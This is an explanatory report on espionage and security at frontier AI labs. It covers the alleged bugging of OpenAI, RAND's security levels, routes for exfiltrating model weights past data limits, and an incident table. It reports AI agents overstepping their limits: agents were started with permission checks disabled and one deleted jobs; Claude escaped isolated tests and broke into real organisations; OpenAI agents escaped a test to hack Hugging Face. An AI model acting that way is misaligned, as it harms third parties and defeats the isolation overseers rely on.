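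- **The communications ministry.** In August and September he was in contact with its representatives, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. The minister also attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco.
- **OpenAI's talks with the Saudis.** He repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs. He looked up a visit by ministry officials on 9 September, then searched for internal messages about it.
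- **Travel and bail.** Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for a few days after his arrest. His wife and infant son flew there in October on tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The Saudi government also offered to help pay his bail.

The Codex searches are the most suspicious of these because they were about how OpenAI saw its dealings with Saudi Arabia, which the Saudi government would want to know. But Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and regularly attended events that brought Silicon Valley and the kingdom together. He could have wanted the information for his own career, especially if he was thinking of taking a job in Saudi Arabia.

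The recruitment messages are ambiguous too. Offering an engineer a job isn't espionage, although an engineer who expects to move may be tempted to take secrets with him. Judging by the dates that are public, the help with travel and bail came after the arrest, and a government may help a citizen in trouble without ever having employed him.

At least one of the recordings is of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government not named in press reports. It may not have been Saudi Arabia, because Saudi officials would have learned little from a recording of a meeting they had attended, except anything OpenAI's staff said before the officials arrived or after they left.

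Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. In a filing on 20 November, his lawyer wrote that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. The defence has also portrayed him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. Curiosity might explain why someone would build a recorder, but it would be a poor explanation for transcribing and cataloguing dozens of meetings, if prosecutors can prove that happened.

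If the allegations are true, the case for now belongs in the lowest of the four grades of state link, "merely to the state's benefit", because the Saudi government stood to gain from knowing OpenAI's plans but prosecutors haven't alleged that it directed or paid him.

### The charge and the fight over bail

Alfozan is charged only with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors don't have to show that the conversations contained trade secrets or that he meant to help a foreign government. Under federal law, people can generally record conversations they take part in, which may be why prosecutors stress that he was absent from many of these meetings.

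Officials nevertheless presented the arrest as a matter of national security. FBI Director Kash Patel said protecting such technology was one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of "foreign threats". About a month later, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

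At a hearing on 24 November, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices and "certainly" had evidence of trade-secret material on his computer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statement, because an employee can have secret material without having stolen it. Prosecutors would have to prove what Alfozan intended, as they did in the Ding case.

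Judge Vince Chhabria, who acquitted Ding of economic espionage, is also involved in this case. Earlier in November he had questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge.

A magistrate judge, Alex Tse, had to decide whether to grant bail. On 19 October he had refused to release Alfozan, citing the plane tickets and the Saudi government's offer to pay a "possibly limitless" amount. In their new request, Alfozan's lawyers relied on the prosecutors' admission that they had found no new evidence of spying. Prosecutors replied that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

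Judge Tse ordered Alfozan's release on 24 November, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." He was describing the case before him, and prosecutors could still bring other charges. Alfozan had to put up half of a $1 million bond, with three friends guaranteeing the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that they argued his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him an incentive to flee. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that his lawyer says he has followed every condition of his release and won't flee. The court scheduled a hearing on the request for 3 December. Alfozan's trial is due to begin on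 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### The Twitter case

The United States has previously prosecuted employees of a technology company for working for Saudi Arabia. In 2019 it charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and an alleged intermediary, Ahmed Almutairi. *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo*, from Slovenia's public broadcaster RTV SLO, reports that prosecutors accused Abouammo of looking up the private details of a prominent critic of the royal family and receiving more than $300,000 and an expensive watch. They alleged that Alzabarah had gained access to data from more than 6,000 accounts, including those of other well-known critics.

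A federal court convicted Abouammo in 2022. The counts included acting as a foreign agent without notifying the attorney general, conspiracy, wire fraud and money laundering, according to WMH Law (2023), which represented a plaintiff suing Twitter. The other two men left the country and have not stood trial.

In that case, prosecutors alleged payments, an intermediary, and searches for information on people whom the Saudi government wanted to identify. Prosecutors have alleged none of this about Alfozan. Abouammo's conviction puts his conduct in the grade "paid or directed by the state". It also shows that, with this kind of evidence, prosecutors can charge someone with being an undeclared foreign agent and don't need an espionage charge.

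The Twitter case may help explain why prosecutors are so worried that Alfozan will flee. Menn reports in *Judge dismisses suit accusing X of conspiring with Saudi Arabia* that the FBI warned Twitter about Saudi spying in 2015, and that the company identified the spy, Alzabarah, within two days and took his laptop. But when Twitter confronted him, he quickly left the United States with his family. OpenAI instead kept Alfozan on its staff until the FBI was ready to arrest him.

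### How labs guard against insiders

AI labs have responded to the threat from insiders by training staff to spot bribery and eavesdropping, tightening access and vetting people more carefully. OpenAI also has a team that searches for surveillance equipment, and this team found the recorder. The company said its AI models helped it understand the device and work out who planted it.

Tighter access controls would probably have helped most in this case. Alfozan had no authority to use the executive room but allegedly got in, so the room needed a lock or an alarm to enforce the rule. Labs could also restrict the information available through their internal AI tools. A tool that can search calendars and messages across a company is useful to employees, but a spy could also use it to learn which room to bug and when.

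Training staff to refuse bribes would have been less relevant. OpenAI paid Alfozan $385,000 a year and gave him shares worth $2.2 million when he joined, and the messages made public so far contain a job offer, not an offer to buy secrets. An employee trained to spot bribes may not think to report a friendly recruiter, so labs should probably ask staff to report unusual contact with foreign officials too.

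Vetting before hiring can catch a false identity, like those some applicants to Anthropic have used. It would have been less likely to stop Alfozan, who had a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and years of experience at Meta. The recordings of OpenAI meetings that prosecutors have described date from September 2026, more than a year after the company hired him. His WhatsApp messages with the Saudi royal apparently began before he joined, but a background check wouldn't normally reveal them. A lab could keep checking employees' searches, movements and foreign contacts, but this would be far more intrusive, and many people might refuse to work there.

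### The dispute over foreign staff

Some people want labs to go further and keep foreign nationals away from their most valuable secrets. At a House hearing in June 2026, some witnesses warned of theft, while others warned against broad suspicion of Chinese people. The same month, the US government briefly barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from the company's newest models.

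The case for restrictions is that a foreign government has more power over some employees than over others. It can threaten relatives who live under its control, appeal to patriotism or offer a career at home. An employee with family and money in another country may also escape prosecution more easily, as Alzabarah did. These concerns also apply to citizens of friendly countries, since Saudi Arabia is an American partner.

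The case against excluding foreign researchers is that many AI researchers in America come from abroad, and there is no evidence that more than a tiny number of them have stolen anything. If labs exclude the rest, they lose good researchers, some of whom may go to work for competitors abroad. An engineer whose American employer doesn't trust him will also be easier to persuade when a recruiter says his own country needs him more.

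Nationality is also an unreliable way to find spies. Abouammo was a US citizen, so a ban on foreigners would not have kept him out of Twitter. Broad suspicion can also make security worse, because a Chinese or Saudi employee who expects to lose his job for being approached has a reason not to report it.

Labs can reasonably ask about foreign ties when someone needs access to model weights or unpublished methods, provided they ask everyone in the same role. The evidence from these cases is too thin to justify excluding whole nationalities. It better supports controls that apply to all staff, since a locked conference room would have kept out an eavesdropper from any country.

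## How well the labs are defended: the RAND security levels

In a 2024 study, RAND used a scale of five security levels to describe what a lab needs to protect its models from attackers, including foreign intelligence services. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. Level 3 should stop criminals and insiders, but RAND didn't design it to stop even routine government operations.

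### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation: (1) amateurs, (2) professional hackers looking for easy targets, (3) criminal syndicates and insiders, (4) leading cyber powers running standard operations, and (5) the most capable states running the few operations they treat as top priorities. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can. Each security level is the protection a lab needs against the class with the same number, so a lab at level 4 should stop most ordinary state operations but not a top-priority one.

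| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, software updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive use, outside security reviews | Not specified |
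| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Restricted ways to use the weights, approval by several people, sweeps for hidden devices | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters | Eight |

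To assign each defence to a security level, RAND asked experts to score its 38 theft techniques for each class of attacker, from 1 (barely feasible) to 5. The experts assumed the victim was an average technology company. RAND then placed the defence against each technique at the lowest level whose corresponding attackers scored above 1. Eight techniques scored 1 for criminals and less capable attackers but higher for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against these techniques.

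The scores are a rough consensus. The experts largely agreed on the measures for levels 1 and 2, and agreed least about state attackers. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

Level 2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied everywhere. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. At level 3, a lab has to assume that an attacker is already inside or knows of a software flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered (a "zero-day"). The lab therefore limits how many people and programs can touch the weights, and staff who need the model use it through software that makes the weights hard to copy. It also checks its suppliers, including those that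 provide its air conditioners.

At level 4, the lab stops trusting ordinary software at critical points, because a state may have many zero-days. It builds the most important restrictions into hardware, vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. At level 5, weights that aren't being used to serve customers stay on a network with no outside connection, and even authorised people can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach this level, and that developers would still have to create some of what it requires.

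Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A lab with excellent guards and encryption can still have a model stolen if a researcher keeps a copy on a laptop. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own machines, which even level 2 forbids, but expected this to become rarer.

### Has RAND revised the levels?

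RAND doesn't appear to have changed the five levels. It revised the study in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgements, correct formatting and make one addition to the detailed list of attack techniques.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic secrets, with five separate "insight security levels". The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and places hold a complete method. A lab could protect its weights to level 3 but its research ideas much less well, because weights can sit on a few guarded servers while ideas are in documents, messages and people's heads.

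The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* uses RAND's term and sets out requirements for AI data centres to reach level 5, but it isn't a revision of RAND's study.

The measures have stayed the same, but attackers have better tools than in 2024. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, warns in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If criminals can now do what only governments could do two years ago, a lab may need stronger measures just to stay at level 3. RAND expected that its lists would need adjusting over time.

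### How long it takes to copy a model

One of the level 4 measures, a limit on outgoing data, relies on models being large. For example, a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief who can send out 100 megabits a second needs about 22 hours to copy it. If the lab limits the connection to 1 megabit a second, the copy takes about 93 days.

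The limit can be this low because text needs little bandwidth. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries about 30,000 tokens a second, enough to serve about 600 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. Customers would hardly notice the limit, and the security team would have three months to catch the thief.

Thieves have several ways around it:

- Compression: the thief can store each parameter in half a byte, which makes the model slightly worse but cuts the 93 days to 46.
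- Several exits: a thief who controls 100 machines, each limited to 1 megabit a second, can send a different part of the model from each and finish in about 22 hours. The lab has to limit the total as well, which is harder when it has millions of customers.
- Insiders: labs have legitimate reasons to move whole models, such as opening a new data centre. Someone who can approve an exception can use it for theft.
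- Physical removal: a terabyte fits on a drive that fits in a pocket. A drive that writes 500 megabytes a second needs about 33 minutes.

RAND wants limits built into the hardware because an intruder who controls the software can switch off a limit that exists only in software. The extra time these limits give defenders is of little use if nobody is watching. Evidence of Linwei Ding's uploads, for example, sat unnoticed in Google's logs for a year and a half.

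RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and thought they would be fairly easy for a lab to adopt. Others said they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate work. Both views are understandable, since a low limit suits a machine that only answers customers in text but would seriously hinder researchers who need to move large files all day.

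Limits on outgoing data also do not protect algorithmic secrets, because even at 1 megabit a second, a thief can send a one-megabyte research document in eight seconds.

### The Financial Times assessment

The Financial Times, citing security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that both companies were at or just below level 3. The secondhand accounts of its story leave out who did the assessments, and how and when they did them. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to Daily Sabah.

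Two experts spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3, Gupta reports. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs could do "a lot more" and should be required to. Neuberger presumably knows the scale well, since RAND thanked her for her help with the 2024 study, but her quoted remarks don't say which level either company has reached.

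The difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 may not mean much. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its own experts disagreed about the details of level 3, so two competent assessors could rate the same lab differently. But if "just below" is right, a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee might succeed in attacking a lab, as well as a government.

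Neither company is at level 4, which matters more because RAND estimated that a leading cyber power could run over 100 standard operations a year. A foreign government could therefore have a good chance of getting into OpenAI or Anthropic without making the company one of its few top priorities, though that doesn't mean any government has got in.

According to Newsit, Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more against advanced state threats, and said that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that companies and governments should work on together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some of them using AI. As reported, neither company disputed the rating. OpenAI's "many layers" could fit level 3 or level 4, depending on how many would still work if the others failed.

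### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic had already made a similar admission in a 186-page risk report covering February to July 2026. According to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the appendix on protecting weights that it designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that combine several zero-days. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. This claim about the whole industry is weaker evidence because Anthropic knows its own systems far better than its competitors', and the claim also makes Anthropic look less exposed by comparison.

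Anthropic calls these protections "AI Safety Level 3", or ASL-3, and activated them in May 2025, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. RAND's similarly named level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones. Anthropic could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's level 3, which is consistent with Rosen's assessment.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Some of them are typical of different RAND levels:

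- Hardware security keys, which staff need to log in, appear at level 2.
- The rule that two people must approve access to the weights matches level 3.
- Lists of permitted programs and limits on outgoing data appear at level 4, although RAND wants the data limits built into hardware, and it isn't clear that Anthropic's are.

Anthropic seems to have adopted some of the stronger measures before completing all those at lower security levels. It blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely any given control works. Hiding the details from attackers is reasonable, but readers have to take the list largely on trust.

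The report describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring raised an alarm, and staff found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but its automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on sensitive machines. No spy was involved, but a spy would look for this kind of gap. RAND's level 3 calls for continuous automated detection of unusual behaviour.

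In another incident, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview and other models. This is probably the same access that the private Discord group had in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which then shut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights. Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, but RAND's level 3 also requires suppliers to be about as secure as the lab, and these companies were not.

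Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder, because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and because attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. It argues that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make stealing weights more attractive, because they close easier ways of getting at a model's abilities. If so, the September 2026 advice to obstruct distillers could lead to more attempts to steal weights, and labs should strengthen their defences against distillation and theft together.

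### OpenAI's commitments and record

OpenAI has given outsiders less to check. In December 2023 it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which links the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous its abilities are. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. In its reply to the Financial Times, OpenAI didn't name any class of attacker that it can or can't stop.

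OpenAI's past incidents give some indication of its security level. The two devices infected in the TanStack attack hadn't yet received the stricter controls that OpenAI was introducing. RAND considers such gaps in coverage the most important problem to fix at level 2. However, a weakness on two employees' devices doesn't show how well OpenAI protects its model weights.

Both companies have also had trouble keeping their own systems isolated. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that Anthropic ran 141,006 hacking tests in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access. In a handful of them, a mistake let Claude reach the internet and break into real organisations. Some of these breaches happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it checked its records after OpenAI disclosed that its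 own agents had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many security specialists would consider this "sloppy".

These failures involved test environments, and the labs may guard their weights more carefully. But levels 4 and 5 depend heavily on isolation, and a company that takes three months to notice that a supposedly isolated system is online would struggle to reach them.

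### Google, Meta and xAI

The accounts of the Financial Times story don't give a level for Google, Meta or xAI. What is known about them is much patchier.

Anthropic says Google DeepMind has adopted a framework "broadly similar" to its own, but we can't judge from a framework how well a company carries it out. The Ding case is more concrete evidence, because Google failed to stop an insider, the kind of attacker that level 3 covers. But he took documents rather than weights, and Google may have improved its defences since.

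Meta has already lost control of a model. RAND wrote in 2024 that one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked beyond recovery, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. RAND didn't describe either as a state attack. Meta publishes the weights of some models but still has to protect those it doesn't release.

There is even less public evidence about xAI. Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop sophisticated state hackers implicitly covers all three companies, but Anthropic hasn't inspected their systems.

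### The NSA's encryption warning

Two days before the Financial Times story, the NSA warned that discoveries by leading AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data. This gave the labs another reason to improve their security. The NSA told agencies that run national security systems to upgrade to "post-quantum" encryption, which should withstand attacks from both conventional and quantum computers, and to isolate and monitor any systems they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

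In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA added that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Some of the reporting was less careful. Gupta, for example, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards, which could suggest that the companies can already read protected messages at will. Anthropic had announced on 30 November that it had found a method quantum computers might use even against post-quantum encryption. A group of specialists who assess such research said that such threats were still largely hypothetical.

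Unreleased results like these are an unusual target because they can harm people unconnected to the lab. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and upgrading the encryption now won't protect those copies.

A limit on outgoing data would barely delay someone stealing a code-breaking method, because a mathematical result may fit into a few pages. A recorder in a room where it is discussed could also be enough to steal it, so the lab would have to restrict who knows the result and where they discuss it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for other research secrets.

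Philip Reiner, who runs the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies needed to secure their models like "the national security assets they've become". He also thought the companies had disclosed their findings responsibly. This suggests that a lab can help by telling the government about such findings early, so agencies can start replacing vulnerable encryption before anyone steals the method. But sharing the result also increases the number of people a spy could approach.

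### What levels 4 and 5 would cost

Reaching security levels 4 and 5 would be expensive, but public estimates in dollars are hard to find, and any total would be partly a guess because some of the equipment doesn't exist yet. RAND describes the burden mainly as lost productivity and years of work. Level 4 may mean changing how data centres are built, checking the source code of every device and hiring people who can find zero-days before an attacker does. For level 5, RAND recommends developing new devices that let a model answer requests without exposing its weights. The labs would also need to protect their data centres better, including against sabotage.

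Security levels 4 and 5 would slow research. At an ordinary lab, a researcher can open a model, try an idea, copy the result to another machine and ask a colleague for help. At level 4, the lab would ban unauthorised devices, restrict researchers to a few approved ways of using the model, and delay some actions until someone had reviewed them. At level 5, if an important system failed, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault, even if customers were waiting.

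RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Better software could make the choice easier, since most staff need to use a model but not to copy it. The experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, as the next step for weight security, though it wasn't ready for large-scale use in mid-2024.

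Protecting ideas would be even more disruptive. For their two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues envision isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers make progress partly by telling each other what they have tried, so compartmentalisation would interfere with their work.

The labs worry that they would lose their lead if security slowed their research. Suppose, for illustration, that an American lab is seven months ahead of its Chinese rivals and that strict security would slow it by three months. With the security, it would keep a four-month lead. Without it, the lab would stay seven months ahead unless someone stole its model, in which case it would lose its lead until it built a better one. On those figures, strict security that works is worth having if the chance of theft without it is above three in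 seven, or about 43 percent. But outsiders can't estimate that chance confidently, and the calculation leaves out any harm a thief could do with the model.

A lab may also care about its lead over other American labs, not just Chinese ones. If Anthropic spent three months on security and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic would fall behind its closest competitor, even if the United States was better off. This is the best economic argument for a security rule that applies to every lab.

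### Should governments require higher levels?

Labs have an incentive to protect their models, but it isn't strong enough to cover losses that fall on other people. If a foreign government used a stolen model against hospitals or banks, the lab wouldn't bear most of the losses. Opponents of regulation argue that labs already have good reasons to protect themselves, because a company that loses its model loses its business. They would rather let American firms innovate quickly and use export controls to slow China down.

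*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes stricter rules for more dangerous models. Low-risk models would face almost no rules. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose safety tests and keep weights and new methods secret. The most dangerous models would require government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances, and officials would treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. In return, the government would share the cost. Arnold considers this better than the transparency rules that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed, because disclosing safety tests doesn't prevent espionage.

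Much of Arnold's evidence, including claims that outsiders can't check, comes from the 2025 Gladstone report, though his argument doesn't depend on proof that China has already broken into the labs. His phrase "military-grade" may also overstate how secure the labs would be. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. And if only cleared staff could work on the most dangerous models, the labs would lose access to many of the foreign researchers they depend on.

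Companies can change their voluntary promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's earlier policy specified the security measures models would need at each level of capability, and that the company committed to pause development if it fell short. Anthropic revised this approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one chapter of recommendations for the whole industry, and others on the company's own safety roadmap and risk reports. The August report, published under this policy, told the public more about Anthropic's weaknesses, but publishing them doesn't oblige the company to fix them.

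A mandatory system would need more than a list of measures. In a study of rules for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND identified four things that make such systems work: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. The law that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI. That guidance could supply the security requirements, but labs wouldn't have to follow it and no inspector would check whether they did.

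RAND also warned that detailed rules may lead a company to concentrate on compliance instead of its own weak points, while vague rules may leave it insecure even if it complies. This is a particular problem for levels 4 and 5, where the experts couldn't agree on what would work.

There is less dispute about government help. RAND thought labs would probably need the national security community's help to reach level 5. Rosen wants the government to give labs specialist expertise and access to classified threat assessments. Nevo's essay for IFP goes further, calling for a national "sprint" to level 5. The Cipher Brief piece also argues for government help, focusing on unreleased models. Even people who oppose security mandates might accept such help, although taxpayers could reasonably object to paying for the security of some of the world's most valuable companies.

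The most defensible first step is probably for governments to require level 3 and have independent inspectors check that labs comply. Experts largely agree on the measures up to that level, the leading labs are reportedly close to it, and it would defend against the insiders and criminals who can already cause serious losses. Governments could meanwhile help develop and test the equipment for levels 4 and 5, then require those levels for the most dangerous models once labs can realistically reach them. Because this work could take years, governments would have to start before they had proof that a state had stolen a model.

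## What the cases share, and whether attacks are growing

No public evidence proves that a foreign government has stolen a frontier lab's models or research. The table lists the eleven main cases and how much is known about each. "Proven" means a court or the affected company has confirmed the claim. "Alleged" means an investigator, prosecutor or witness has given specific evidence for it, and "asserted" means someone has made the claim without saying what the evidence is.

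| Case | When | Route | What was taken | State link | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | 2022–2023 | Insider | 1,255 documents on AI data centres | Merely to the state's benefit | Theft proven in court; appeals pending |
| OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | Remote intrusion | Details of its technologies | None known | Break-in alleged |
| SweetSpecter, OpenAI | May 2024 | Phishing | Nothing reported | Suspected China-based group; grade unclear | Emails proven; link to China alleged |
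| Distillation by Chinese companies | Late 2024 to mid-2026 | Customer accounts | Models' answers | Tolerated, if US agencies are right | Copying alleged; government awareness asserted |
| Two US data centres | Undated; reported April 2025 | Unknown | Intellectual property at one; failed sabotage at the other | No attacker named | Asserted |
| GTG-1002, Anthropic | September 2025 | Customer accounts | Other organisations' data | Run, paid or directed by China, according to Anthropic | Misuse proven; link to China alleged |
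| Amazon's Gulf data centres | From March 2026 | Drones and missiles | Nothing; sites damaged | Run by Iran | March strikes proven |
| Axios library, OpenAI | March 2026 | Supplier | Nothing confirmed | State-backed by North Korea, according to Microsoft | Infection proven; link alleged |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | April 2026 | Contractor's access | Use of the model | None known | Alleged; the group demonstrated its access |
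| TanStack library, OpenAI | May 2026 | Supplier | Some credentials | None known | Theft proven |
| Recorder at OpenAI | September 2026 | Insider, hidden device | Recordings of meetings | Merely to the state's benefit | Device proven; Alfozan's role alleged |

### What the cases have in common

None of these cases involves a known theft of model weights. In seven of the eleven, the attackers got in through people or software the lab already trusted. They were employees, contractors or customers, or they hid malicious code in software the lab used. Most of these incidents could have happened even if the lab had kept its weights on a perfectly isolated server.

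Other industries have the same problem. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, 82 percent of the attacks the security company detected in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51 percent in 2020. Intruders increasingly log in with valid passwords or use connections the victim has approved.

The cases with the clearest losses have the weakest links to a state. Ding took more than a thousand documents and the TanStack attackers took credentials, but nobody has shown that a government was behind either theft. The evidence that a state was responsible is much better for the Iranian strikes and fairly good for the Axios attack, but no lab is known to have lost secrets in either.

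Tips and leaks exposed Ding's theft, SweetSpecter's emails and the 2023 breach. Without them, the table might list fewer cases, so the count depends partly on luck.

Five of the eleven cases date from 2026, but none of the five is a known attempt by a government to steal a lab's secrets. Of the five, the Iranian strikes and the Axios attack have the clearest links to a state, but there is no sign that either was aimed at a lab. Of all eleven cases, SweetSpecter, in 2024, looks most like a foreign group targeting a lab's research.

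### What CrowdStrike's figures count

Eleven cases are too few to establish a trend, so people who say attacks are growing often cite CrowdStrike. The company watches its customers' systems for intruders and publishes several reports a year.

| Finding | Period | What CrowdStrike counted |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked activity up 150% | 2024, compared with 2023 | Activity by Chinese groups in all industries |
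| China-linked activity up 38% | 2025, compared with 2024 | Activity by Chinese groups in all industries |
| Attacks by AI-enabled groups up 89% | 2025, compared with 2024 | Attacks by criminals and states that use AI |
| China behind 58.5% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions | April 2025 to March 2026 | Intrusions at technology companies, leaving out one North Korean group |
| All intrusions up about 4% | July 2025 to June 2026, compared with the previous year | Intrusions by criminals and states in all industries |

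None of these figures is limited to attacks on frontier labs, and they may leave out attacks on labs that don't use CrowdStrike.

#### The rises of 150 and 38 percent

CrowdStrike (2025) announced the 150 percent rise as a surge in Chinese espionage. That rise brought activity in 2024 to two and a half times its 2023 level. Another 38 percent rise in 2025 would bring it to about three and a half times the 2023 level, if CrowdStrike counted the same thing each time. It may not have, because it describes the 2024 rise in terms of "activity", "operations" and "attacks", while CrowdStrike (2026) describes the 2025 rise as one in "intrusions".

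The rise in 2024 was much smaller in technology, the sector AI labs belong to. According to the report, as quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2025), Chinese activity rose by 50 percent in government, technology and telecommunications, the three sectors these groups attack most. Rises of 200 to 300 percent in industries such as finance, media and manufacturing pushed up the overall figure.

CrowdStrike rarely gives the numbers behind its percentages, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Cyber Espionage Jumps 150%, CrowdStrike Finds* (2025) reports the company's claim that it blocked over 330 intrusion attempts by Chinese groups. If that is the total for 2024, it averages about one a day across all CrowdStrike customers. Only a small fraction could have targeted a handful of AI labs.

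Writers have nevertheless used these figures to support broader claims. The Cipher Brief piece on unreleased models cites the 150 percent rise as evidence that China has the means to steal them. That is reasonable evidence about China's hackers in general, but it doesn't measure how often they attack labs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Scaling Intelligence* (2026) calls the 38 percent rise "a tempo impractical without AI assistance". But Chinese activity grew far faster the year before, when AI tools were weaker, so the 2025 rise is not by itself evidence that the attackers used AI.

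#### The 89 percent rise

The 89 percent figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, including criminal gangs, regardless of what the AI contributed to each attack. A gang that carries out 50 attacks a year might start using a chatbot to translate its phishing emails. If CrowdStrike then counts the gang as AI-enabled, the total rises by up to 50, even though the gang attacks no more often than before.

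Some of the growth is probably real, since CrowdStrike also found that most groups that had adopted AI carried out more attacks. But its summary doesn't separate this increase from the effect of more groups adopting AI. Either way, the figure describes how attackers work and doesn't show whom they attack.

#### The finding on technology companies

In June 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) published a report on the technology industry under the headline "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". The company's blog post on the report is more cautious, saying that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China (CrowdStrike, 2026). This is an inference from China's policy of seeking self-sufficiency in important technologies. None of the post's examples of Chinese attacks involves the theft of an AI model. In one, a group targeted email systems that might give it access to government messages.

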